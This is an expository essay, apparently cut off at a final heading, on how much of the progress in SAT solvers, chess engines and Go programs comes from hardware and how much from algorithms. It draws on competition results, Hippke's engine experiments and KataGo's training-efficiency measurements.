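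Both sides have an interest in the answer. Biere and colleagues all organise or take part in the SAT competition, and they acknowledge that they benefit from evidence that its winners are improving, a point one of their reviewers had raised. Biere also wrote several of the winning solvers. Marques-Silva and Sakallah wrote GRASP, which introduced clause learning, so the claim puts their own work among the last major advances. Biere and colleagues published their solvers, patches and logs, so others can at least check their counts.

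### Uses outside the competitions

The competitions test solvers on unrelated formulas, but many users need to solve a long series of similar ones. An engineer might ask whether a circuit can fail within ten steps, then within eleven, and so on. An incremental solver keeps useful learned clauses from one formula to the next instead of starting again. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT*, investigated whether recent competition gains carry over to incremental solving.

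They compared MiniSat with competition winners from 2016 to 2020. One of their applications was MaxSAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Programs often solve it by calling a SAT solver repeatedly. According to Biere and colleagues, the newer solvers did no better than MiniSat on MaxSAT instances, except in two families. One possible reason is that individual calls are often short, so elaborate simplification may take more time than it saves.

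Results for other uses are more favourable. Biere and colleagues cite a study in which CaDiCaL was far faster than MiniSat at finding the variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. Biere develops CaDiCaL and co-wrote that study. They also cite Bruno Dutertre's tests on formulas about fixed-length binary numbers. Newer solvers beat MiniSat there too, but the competition's second-best solver came only seventh. Progress on competition instances therefore seems a poor guide to progress in any particular application.

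### The competitions since 2022

*SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a University of Freiburg page by Kissat's developers, reports that a new version of Kissat won all three main-track categories in 2024, far ahead of runners-up descended from earlier versions. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that they submitted essentially the same Kissat the following year. They had worked on CaDiCaL instead because Kissat lacks many features, including incremental solving.

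In 2025, an entry called Kissat-public came second, solving 321 of 400 instances, six fewer than the winner. If it was the 2024 version of Kissat, that year's best solver, this is a rare comparison of two years' best solvers on instances that were mostly new to both. The improvement of only six instances in a year would fit the slow progress that the museum shows between jumps. The match is uncertain because the list of entrants includes a second Kissat entry with a similar name.

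The 2025 contest also showed that solvers can depend on particular machines. Developers were used to 128 gigabytes of memory, but the organisers' new computers had 30. Codel and colleagues report that several runs crashed when they tried to use 20 gigabytes, some while reading huge formulas and others while checking long proofs.

The 2026 winner combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries. For example, all the pigeons in the formula about pigeons and holes are interchangeable, so a solver that has ruled out one arrangement need not try the same arrangement with two pigeons swapped. A similar combination entered in 2025 but did not reach the top three. It will not be clear whether the 2026 win marks another jump until someone runs the 2025 and 2026 winners on the same instances.

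### Crediting individual solvers

The Shapley value can also divide credit among solvers. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the SAT competitions. In such an analysis, the credit is divided among individual solvers instead of between hardware and software, and the value of a group of solvers is the performance of its virtual best solver.

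In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) objected that this way of assigning credit is unfair to older algorithms that advanced the field but have since been overtaken. On the museum's 2011 test set, MiniSat solved 193 instances and the 2022 winner solved 249. Suppose the winner solved every instance MiniSat did. MiniSat then adds 193 instances if it joins first and none if it joins second, so it receives the average, 96.5. The 2022 winner receives the other 152.5, even though it solved only 56 instances that MiniSat had not.

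Their alternative, the temporal Shapley value, averages only over orders in which older solvers join before newer ones. MiniSat then receives credit for all 193 of its instances and the 2022 winner for 56. The result still depends on which solvers are in the collection. If nobody had preserved MiniSat or any other early solver, the 2022 winner would receive credit for all 249.

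## Running old and new chess engines with equal computing power

A tester can imitate a slower or faster machine by changing how long a chess engine thinks about each move. Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would use old and new engines to divide progress in chess among three causes:

- better software
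- bigger computers
- software that is better adapted to bigger computers

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much progress a very large investment in software research would produce. Better software matters most for that forecast, since a technique that helps only on a bigger computer is no use until someone has that computer. He thought public information was enough to separate the effects of better software and bigger computers, but not to measure the effect of adapting software to bigger computers.

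### Two matches

The experiment needs two engines from very different times, each close to the best of its day, and a typical machine from each period. Such a machine is the engine's native hardware, the kind its developers wrote it for. Christiano proposed two matches:

- **Old-machine match:** the old engine runs on its native hardware, and testers find how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it.
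- **New-machine match:** the new engine runs on its native hardware, and testers find how much computing power the old engine needs to beat it.

In Christiano's illustration, the new engine wins the match on the old machine with 1% of that machine's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's computing power to win on the new machine. The new software is then worth 6.6 doublings of computing power on the old machine and 13.3 on the new one, and half of the larger figure comes from adaptation to hardware.

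The old-machine match tends to understate software progress, because developers no longer try to make engines play well on such machines. According to Hippke, who ran most of the experiments described below, Stockfish's developers test their changes in fast games with a few million nodes per move, and competitions reward strength at still higher counts. He thought nobody optimised engines for lower node counts.

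The new-machine match includes adaptation because many search techniques, like alpha-beta pruning, save more work in deeper searches. Based on figures in *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, Stockfish 10 examines 6.6 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to search 20 levels deep from the starting position, 21 times as many to reach 30 levels, and 338 times as many to reach 49.

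Searches to the same depth can differ in quality, because newer versions skip more moves. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, reports on his page *Experiments* that his old-fashioned engine ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched four levels deep, but only 30% when both searched twelve. Stockfish's way of skipping moves seems to work well only in fairly deep searches, which a slow machine may not have time for.

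### Stockfish on the machines of the 1990s

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) ran something close to the old-machine match a year before Christiano proposed it. A hardware overhang exists when computers are fast enough for a task but nobody has written good enough software. To measure it, Hippke took Stockfish 8, a strong engine from 2016 without a neural network, and reduced the number of nodes it could search. He had it play about 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a year.

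Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at modern speed and about 3,000 at the speed of a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a common home computer in 1997. At 68 million instructions per second, a speed that a 486 processor from 1994 could reach, its rating fell to 2,850, Hippke's figure for Garry Kasparov. With 2016 software, a desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

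Hippke thought his estimates of computing power were probably accurate to within 20% and certainly to within 50%, and that the dates could be off by up to two years. Another possible source of error is that Kasparov's rating comes from games against people, while Stockfish's comes from games against other engines.

Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), started from Stockfish 8's published CCRL rating of 3,302 points. The engine had that rating when it played 40 moves in 15 minutes on a processor where it searched 777,000 nodes per second, which is 22.5 seconds, or 17.5 million nodes, per move. Hippke matched the engine against a copy with half the time, then kept halving the time until it reached 4,300 nodes per move.

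He also replaced the general measures of processor speed with Stockfish's own speed on old computers. This moved the year Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines reached that level in about 2006, so he still found an overhang of roughly ten years.

The new date is hard to reconcile with the 22.5 seconds per move of his baseline. He lists a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes per second, or about 140,000 nodes in 22.5 seconds. In his results, Stockfish 8 rates about 2,980 points with that many nodes, well above Kasparov. The 1997 date appears to correspond to only about one second per move. With more thinking time, the date would move back to the early 1990s.

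### The falling value of a doubling

The follow-up also shows how much the value of extra computing power depends on where an engine starts. Hippke compared his results with those of a similar experiment on Houdini 3, an engine from 2013. The table averages the gains over groups of doublings because the gains from single doublings vary erratically. For example, one doubling added 53 points to Stockfish 8, while the doubling just below it added 175.

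| Nodes per move (approximate) | Stockfish 8: points per doubling | Houdini 3: points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 34,000 | 271 | 242 |
| 34,000 to 270,000 | 105 | 157 |
| 270,000 to 2.2 million | 70 | 114 |
| Over 2.2 million | 21 | 79 |

The forum rule of about 70 points per doubling fits Stockfish 8 only in the third row of the table. Houdini's gains per doubling fell more evenly and stayed above 70 points up to about 4 million nodes per move. Christiano asked whether Stockfish was much better optimised for small machines, but Hippke could say only that the curve depends on the engine.

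The lowest figure in the table may be too low. Hippke's first halving lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points in a match of 100 games. If 60% of those games were draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 57 points to a gain of 29. Schröder's tests with Stockfish 9 suggest a gentler decline. Doubling the time added 109 points when the slower copy had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 66 points when it had two minutes, and about 45 when it had 20 minutes, though the 20-minute match also had only 100 games.

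Draws explain some of the decline. In Schröder's matches, the share of draws rose from 55% to 67% as the time increased. A participant in the forum discussion *Doubling of time control* extrapolated a similar series for the engine Komodo and guessed that doubling the time would add nothing once Komodo reached 3,700 to 3,800 points, because every game against itself would be a draw.

### Old engines on new machines

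Christiano also wanted to see how an old engine would do on modern hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first compared two engines over a shorter interval, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). Good home processors became about eight times as fast between those years (three doublings). Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power to play as well as Stockfish 13 (five doublings). Hardware therefore contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

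Hippke attributed 30 to 50% of the improvement to hardware, but his calculation has a mistake. He found that Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing power. He divided this by Stockfish 13's lead over Stockfish 3, which was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Both leads were measured on equal machines, so they include only the software gain. The total gain is the lead plus 189 points, which makes the hardware share 33% with the CCRL figure and 23% with the team's.

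To compare engines further apart in time, Christiano had suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 world championship. Hippke found no way to connect old versions of Fritz to modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6.0 from the mid-1990s, which Schröder had adapted. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in an overnight run. The gap is therefore large, but these games can't be used to measure it because any sufficiently big lead would produce the same score.

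Hippke then rented a server and ran 1,911 games between Rebel and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which he converted into a lead of 941 rating points for Stockfish, give or take 63. Subtracting this from Stockfish's rating of 3,630 gave Rebel 2,689 on the modern machine, compared with 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. The modern machine accounted for 274 points, or 23%, of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine. Software accounted for the other 77%.

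The 274 points are less certain than the match result because they depend on Stockfish's rating. Elsewhere in the post, Hippke quotes a list in which Stockfish 13 has 3,544 points and Rebel has 2,415. With 3,544 instead of 3,630, the new machine adds only 188 of the 1,129 points between the two engines, or 17%. The rating of 3,630 also assumes 17.5 million nodes per move. At the server's speed of 1.5 million nodes per second and about 2.1 seconds per move, Stockfish examined only about 3 million.

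Hippke concluded that no single percentage describes hardware's share of the progress well. He put that share at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25, because extra computing power adds less and less to an old engine. Correcting the mistake in the Stockfish calculation makes this difference much smaller. However, an estimate for earlier years, when extra computing power still added a lot to an engine's strength, fits his argument. Schröder, in *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, quotes a comparison by the forum member Kai Laskos, who credited hardware with 150 of the 280 points gained between the best engine of 1987 and Rebel 6.0, or 54%.

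### How much is adaptation?

Hippke also slowed the new engines down. Stockfish 13 at 375,000 nodes per move matched Stockfish 3 at 10 million, which is about 27 times as many. This is close to the factor of 32 he found by speeding up the old engine, so there is little sign of adaptation between the two versions. But this match had only ten games, too few to detect even a 100-point difference in rating.

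The results for Rebel are very different. Stockfish 13 matched it using 0.026 seconds per move to Rebel's 21, a factor of about 800, or 9.6 doublings. Hippke took the modern machine to be about 200 times as fast as the Pentium, which means Rebel gained about 36 Elo points per doubling. At that rate, Rebel would need 26 doublings, or about 80 million times the computing power, to close the 941-point gap with Stockfish. Diminishing returns would raise that figure further, and nobody has tested the estimate by running the match.

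The large difference between 9.6 and 26 doublings may come from the shape of the engines' strength curves rather than from anyone tuning Stockfish for big machines. Slowing Stockfish down moves it onto the steep part of its curve, where it loses many points with each halving, while speeding Rebel up moves it along a flatter part, where it gains few with each doubling. The two factors would differ in this way even if Stockfish were stronger by the same number of points at every speed.

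The Stockfish project's tests of versions 14 and 17 show this effect on a smaller scale. With one set of openings, version 17 led by 165 points in games of about ten seconds per side and by 164 in games of about a minute, but version 14 needed about 6 times the thinking time to draw level in the short games and about 16 times in the longer ones. Quadrupling its thinking time gained version 14 124 points in the short games but only 76 in the longer ones. The factor of 16 is an extrapolation, since the listed tests stop at eight times the thinking time, when version 17 was still ahead.

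Measured in rating points, a new version's lead can shrink as computing power grows. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, 470 points above Stockfish 9 at its shortest time limit, 338 at the middle one and 268 at the longest. In the matches between versions 14 and 17, however, the newer engine's advantage grew with computing power when counted in doublings. Christiano's method measures the advantage in computing power, so its estimate of adaptation includes the effect of diminishing returns as well as any deliberate tuning.

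Hippke's later graphs of Fritz and Stockfish 8 come closest to Christiano's old-machine match. At the level of the 1995 champion, the newer software needed about a fiftieth of the computing power, a gain of 5.6 doublings. Newer hardware cut the cost of playing at that level by a factor of well over 1,000, or more than ten doublings, so software contributed at most 36% of the total doublings. At the level of a 2015 engine, software looks far more important, because practically no amount of hardware would bring the old engine up to that level.

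### Checking a rough split

Before running the tests on old engines, Hippke gave Christiano a quick estimate of how much progress came from software and how much from hardware. Stockfish had gained about 700 points in eight years at constant computing power. Over the same period, he wrote, computing power had grown about 400-fold, which at 70 points per doubling gave 375 points. He rounded this to 70% from software and 30% from hardware. He had first assigned the 70% to hardware, but corrected this when Christiano asked about it.

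The arithmetic contains another error, probably a 400-fold increase that should be 40-fold. A 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which at 70 points each would add 605 points, not 375. A 40-fold increase would add about 375, and is also what eight years of doubling every 18 months would produce. Software's share is 65% with a 40-fold increase and 54% with a 400-fold one.

The 700 points are also doubtful. As another commenter pointed out, they come from matches between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate gains. If they exaggerate as much as in the comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13, where 631 points in the team's tests became 379 on the CCRL list, the true gain was about 420 points. The eightfold growth that Hippke later found for home processors gives a third possible value for hardware:

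| Growth in computing power | Hardware gain at 70 points per doubling | Software share with a gain of 700 | Software share with a gain of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 210 points | 77% | 67% |
| 40-fold | 373 points | 65% | 53% |
| 400-fold | 605 points | 54% | 41% |

All six shares use the same 70 points per doubling, although Hippke's own experiments show values from 14 to 335.

### Controlling the matches

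Equal thinking time on the same processor does not guarantee a fair match, partly because of memory. Engines keep a hash table, a store of positions they have already examined, to avoid searching them again. Hippke gave each engine 128 megabytes in his 2021 matches, which was possible but uncommon on machines of the 486 era. A table that large could make the new engine look stronger than it would have been on a typical old machine.

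The bias is probably modest. In the Stockfish project's tests, cutting Stockfish 15.1's hash table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 48 Elo points in games of about a minute per side, and cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered it by 95 points in games of about four minutes. The loss depends on how full the table gets, and a slow machine fills it slowly. For games of ten seconds per side, the Stockfish FAQ recommends only 16 megabytes.

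An opening book stores good moves for the beginning of the game, and an endgame table stores the result of every position with only a few pieces left. Christiano wanted to exclude both if producing them took more computing power than people could afford in the old engine's day, because including them would make human research look more productive than it was. The same objection applies to the neural networks Stockfish has used since version 12, because training them took a great deal of computing power.

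Hippke left out opening books and endgame tables. He thought books had little influence and estimated that the largest endgame tables, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 points. The Stockfish project tested a smaller set covering up to six pieces and measured a gain of about 15 points for versions 6 to 11, and 3 for version 15.

Testers have to choose starting positions even if neither engine has an opening book. In the project's tests, Stockfish 15 was 555 points stronger than Stockfish 7 with one collection of openings, 628 with another and 661 with a third.

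Using several processor cores puts most old engines at a disadvantage. According to Hippke, almost all engines before about 1996 used them badly or not at all. Christiano proposed using just one processor for the old hardware. The number of cores also matters for the new engine. In one of the project's tests, eight cores added 179 points to Stockfish, while eight times as much thinking time on one core added 218. Hippke's eightfold figure for home processors counts all their cores, but he simulated it with extra thinking time, so he probably overstated the hardware gain somewhat.

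The gain from extra cores is also hard to classify. In *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*, Jouni Uski guessed that 64 cores might be worth 200 points and asked whether that was a software or a hardware gain. The gain requires both the cores and a program that can divide the search among them, so it belongs under adaptation. Developers are still extending this ability. Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, removed a limit of 1,024 threads, the parallel strands of work that an engine spreads across the cores.

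Processor instructions can bias the result in either direction. Newer processors have instructions that handle several numbers at once, and Stockfish 8 would not run on very old processors until someone recompiled it without those instructions. Shortening the thinking time on a modern processor leaves them in use, which makes the new engine look too strong. Measuring speeds on real old computers avoids this error, but it shows only how well modern code runs there without being adapted to the hardware. Hippke thought that programmers could perhaps make Stockfish a few times faster on such machines.

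The result also depends on the opponents. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, compared its 1995 and 2010 versions on the same hardware. The newer version was 360 points stronger, according to the blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, but comparing two versions of one engine can exaggerate the gain.

Even ratings from a large pool of engines may exaggerate differences in strength. In the forum discussion *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), Larry Kaufman reported that rating differences shrank by about a third when he tested engines against Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine. Christiano preferred direct matches because they show how much computing power makes two engines equally strong, without first converting results into ratings. But he also wanted to check the results against a third engine, in case one of the two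 did unusually well against the other.

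## Counting the cost of training in Go and chess programs that learn

A match with equal thinking time on the same machine leaves out the computing that developers used before the match. This matters less for a hand-written engine, whose knowledge came largely from its programmers. A program with a neural network may have learned from millions of earlier games, which took far more computing to generate than any match. Training computing produces the network, and the program uses playing computing to choose its moves.

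AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random settings and improves in a loop:

1. In each position, the program runs a tree search in which the network suggests moves and evaluates positions, so it needs no playouts.
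2. It picks moves according to how often the search visited them, and plays the game to the end.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 60% of the search's visits go to that move. Training raises the probability towards 60%, so the next search tries the move sooner. The network in effect stores some of the work of earlier searches.

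Training can replace much of the computing that a program would otherwise do during play. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 had a rating of 3,144, using 176 graphics processors (GPUs) for five seconds a move. AlphaGo Zero looks far more efficient if we count only the computing done during play, but much of the difference comes from the work it did during training.

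In one three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, computing for about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 390 million seconds, or more than 12 years, of computing, which DeepMind must have spread over many machines. Playing one side of a 200-move game at five seconds a move takes 500 seconds, so on similar machines the run used as much computation as playing about 780,000 games. Training is practically all of the computation for someone who plays one game, but it adds less than 1% for someone who plays a hundred million.

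### AlphaGo and the old trend

Before 2013, Go programs gained about one stone a year, and Grace attributed around half of that to hardware. The pace of AlphaGo's gains was very different. Silver and colleagues rated four versions in a single tournament at five seconds a move. The later ones ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks:

| Version | Main result | Playing hardware | Elo rating |
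|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, has a rating of about 1,900 in a chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). AlphaGo Fan is therefore rated about 1,240 points higher, but it also used much more hardware. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, AlphaGo played its October 2015 match on 1,202 CPUs as well as the 176 GPUs.

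In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage examined DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on smaller machines. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and another leading program, Zen. On these figures, about 940 of the 1,240 points, or three-quarters, disappear when AlphaGo runs on a machine closer to those of its rivals. The estimate is rough because the tests on smaller machines allowed only two seconds a move, and even the smallest version had a GPU, which Crazy Stone did not.

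Another way to estimate hardware's share is to suppose that an older program, Crazy Stone, had run on AlphaGo's hardware. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 processors, so AlphaGo had about 33 times as many, or five doublings. In Dailey's experiment on a small board, each doubling added 100 points. At that rate Crazy Stone would have gained 500 points, or 40% of the jump. It would probably have gained less, because Go programs made poor use of large clusters and the GPUs would not have helped a program without a neural network. As with SAT solvers, hardware's share depends on whether hardware or software improves first, and averaging the two orders gives about 58%.

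Neither calculation includes AlphaGo's training. Even the one-GPU version used networks that DeepMind had trained beforehand, partly on human games from the KGS server. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on the program, while Facebook had one or two working on darkfmcts3, one of the strongest rival programs.

Playing hardware can't explain the gains after March 2016, because the amount used fell. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs. Okun, who reported from the May 2017 summit in China where AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie, gives an even lower figure of one TPU for that version, and says it used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. The chips may have differed in speed, but AlphaGo Zero's would have to be about twelve times as fast as AlphaGo Lee's to provide the same computing power during play.

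Some of this gain came from better network designs. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and gave each the same search and five seconds a move. Switching to a residual network, in which each group of layers adds a correction to what it receives, gained over 600 points. Using one network instead of two to suggest moves and evaluate positions gained about 600 more. These comparisons hold the training games fixed, so they are better evidence of algorithmic progress than the ratings of the finished programs.

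### What extending the trend would have missed

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, a few years earlier than a forecaster extending the old trend would have predicted. Brundage reports that darkfmcts3 had reached 5 dan on KGS, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. If Lee's level corresponds to amateur 9 dan, as computer-go.info assumes for top professionals, those programs were two to four stones behind him. At a stone a year, they would have caught up between 2018 and 2020.

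The forecast could have been closer if it had been made earlier. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, which makes the error two years. Progress on KGS then slowed, so extrapolating again a few years later would probably have given a worse answer. Some experts were further off, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and had expected superhuman play to take another decade.

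The forecaster would have made a bigger mistake about the following two years. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 2,041 points above AlphaGo Fan's. Converting that to stones is risky, because matches between related programs exaggerate gains and a stone may be worth more points at this level. But even at 500 points a stone, the gain is about four stones in two years, twice the old rate. A forecaster who expected half the gain to come from faster playing machines would also have missed that computing was moving from play to training.

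Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends on what the trend includes. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little innovation over earlier AI technology. Brundage thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort. The two claims are compatible, because playing strength can jump when someone spends far more on mostly existing methods. A forecaster who looks only at a graph of playing strength has no warning of such a jump.

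### KataGo's cheaper training

The cleanest way to measure progress within the new method is to compare the computing needed to train programs to equal strength. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares Wu's program KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method. ELF OpenGo trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same model, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo therefore needed about one-fiftieth of the computing, which amounts to 5.6 doublings in efficiency.

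Wu checked that KataGo was really as strong. It won 239 of 400 games when both programs examined 1,600 playouts per move, and also won matches with equal thinking time. He then removed one technique at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. The last column gives the extra training that the full system's technique saved:

| Technique removed | What it does | Training needed without it |
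|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of searches | Produces more finished games | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts with pruning | Tries unlikely moves without teaching the network to copy bad ones | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network more to learn from each position | 1.30 times |
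| Predicting ownership and score | Shows which part of the board the network misjudged | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones a player can capture by force | 1.55 times |

KataGo varies the length of its searches to address a conflict in the original method. A finished game gives the network many positions from which to learn good moves, but only one result from which to learn who was winning. Short searches let the program play more games and so produce more results, but long searches give the network better moves to imitate. KataGo therefore runs a long search on a quarter of its turns and a short one on the rest, and the network learns only from the turns with a long search.

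Predicting ownership helps because a single game result contains little information. If a program loses a game after misjudging one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss. A network that also has to predict who will own each point gets a correction for that corner.

Multiplying the six factors gives 9.1, or 3.2 doublings. The techniques in the first four rows, which do not directly depend on the rules of Go, account for a factor of about 3.6, and those in the last two rows for about 2.6. The 50-fold saving is more than five times the product of all six. Wu suspected that the short tests understated the effect of techniques whose benefit was still growing, and that infrastructure and implementation explained some of the remaining gap. The tests also did not vary KataGo's practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages.

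The product is uncertain because it treats the techniques as independent. As in the SAT comparison, a gain that needs two techniques counts twice. If two techniques do the same job, removing either one loses little, so the product is too low.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Wu estimated a reduction in compute of about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, against Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also reproduced DeepMind's method. The compute figure for Leela Zero is highly approximate, and Wu did not count the compute behind some games it used from ELF OpenGo's networks. Still, a forecaster should hesitate to turn the 50-fold figure into a yearly rate when a comparison with another program from the same period gives a figure one-fifth as large.

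Later versions of KataGo used far more computing for training than Wu's original run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, puts the training of KataGo's latest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run. This 29-fold increase offset most of the 50-fold reduction. The later networks are stronger than the original, but both the additional computing and further changes to the program contributed to the gain.

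### Trading training for search

To add training and search computation together, a researcher needs to know how much search a given amount of training can replace. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by DeepMind's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them in about 700 million games. The small boards let him compare the ratings with perfect play.

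In the range where strength was rising steadily, ten times the training computing added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. Jones then varied the search on the 9 by 9 board from 1 to 512 nodes. At equal strength, ten times as much training computing replaced about 15 times as much playing computing, until the search was down to a single node. If T is training computing and S is playing computing per move, equal strength requires roughly

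T^1.18 × S = constant

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Suppose a program costs one million units to train and 150 units per move to run. An equally strong program with ten times the training costs ten million units to train and 10 per move to run. The second costs nine million more at the start and saves 140 units a move, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 64,000 moves.

Jones's exchange rate also implies that a match with equal computing during play can be badly misleading. If a developer trains the same algorithm ten times as long, the program will appear to have become 15 times as efficient, and a researcher who ignored training would record 3.9 doublings of algorithmic progress where there was none.

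The rate of 15 to 10 may not hold elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that training compute had similar effects in Connect Four and Pentago, but a different effect when it applied the same formula to Jones's Hex data. It suggests that the games or the network designs could explain the difference. Chess programs also search far more than 512 nodes, and at that scale extra search adds less playing strength.

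Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives recent figures for chess. He trained a small network from random settings on one machine with eight GPUs for two and a half days, or 20 GPU-days. Its rating against versions of Stockfish 13 with limited search rose as follows:

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
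| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

If extra training added about the same number of points at every search length, it would replace much more search at the bottom of the table than at the top. Braun's run is impressive for its cost, but it doesn't measure a saving over earlier chess programs, because he didn't train an older method to the same strength on the same machine. He also considered tuning his system on small Go boards but decided the results were unlikely to transfer to chess, so KataGo's factors may differ in another game.

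### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Chess programs have used networks successfully in two ways. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero for several games, took one of them, using a large network and examining fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists its speed as 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's method.

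Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search and replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that most modern engines now do this, using an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) credits the technique to Nasu in 2018. The first layer of an NNUE adds together lists of numbers, one for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one, instead of recalculating the whole layer. The network therefore needs so little computation that an ordinary processor can use it to evaluate millions of positions.

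Leela loses more strength on a weak machine than a traditional engine does. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke found that Leela would reach about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz 1990s Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half the computing power to reach that level. Leela fell behind especially without a GPU, and its larger networks may not fit into an old machine's memory. On stronger hardware, networks like Leela's can outperform traditional engines. The estimated improvement of Leela's method over Stockfish 8 can therefore be positive or negative depending on the machine, so part of its gain comes from being better suited to stronger hardware.

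Leela's rating of 3,000 on a Pentium is also well above Kasparov's 2,850. A home computer of the 1990s could have played at that level with Leela's network, but could not have trained it in a reasonable time.

It is less clear how much old machines weaken NNUE, because Hippke's tests on them used Stockfish 8, which has no network. NNUE consists of many small calculations that modern processors do several at a time and an early Pentium would have to do one by one. Short thinking times on modern processors don't seem to weaken it, since Stockfish 18 had its largest rating lead over the network-free Stockfish 9 at the shortest time limit. However, comparisons based on node counts can overstate NNUE's benefit, because they leave out the extra time a network takes to evaluate each position.

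On the CCRL list of 19 April 2026, Stockfish had a rating of 3,652 and Leela 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The 208-point gap does not account for how much training either program needed. Leela also depends heavily on search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) rated one of Leela's networks at 2,292 when it played the most probable move and 2,858 when it used 400 simulations.

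### Hardware or algorithms?

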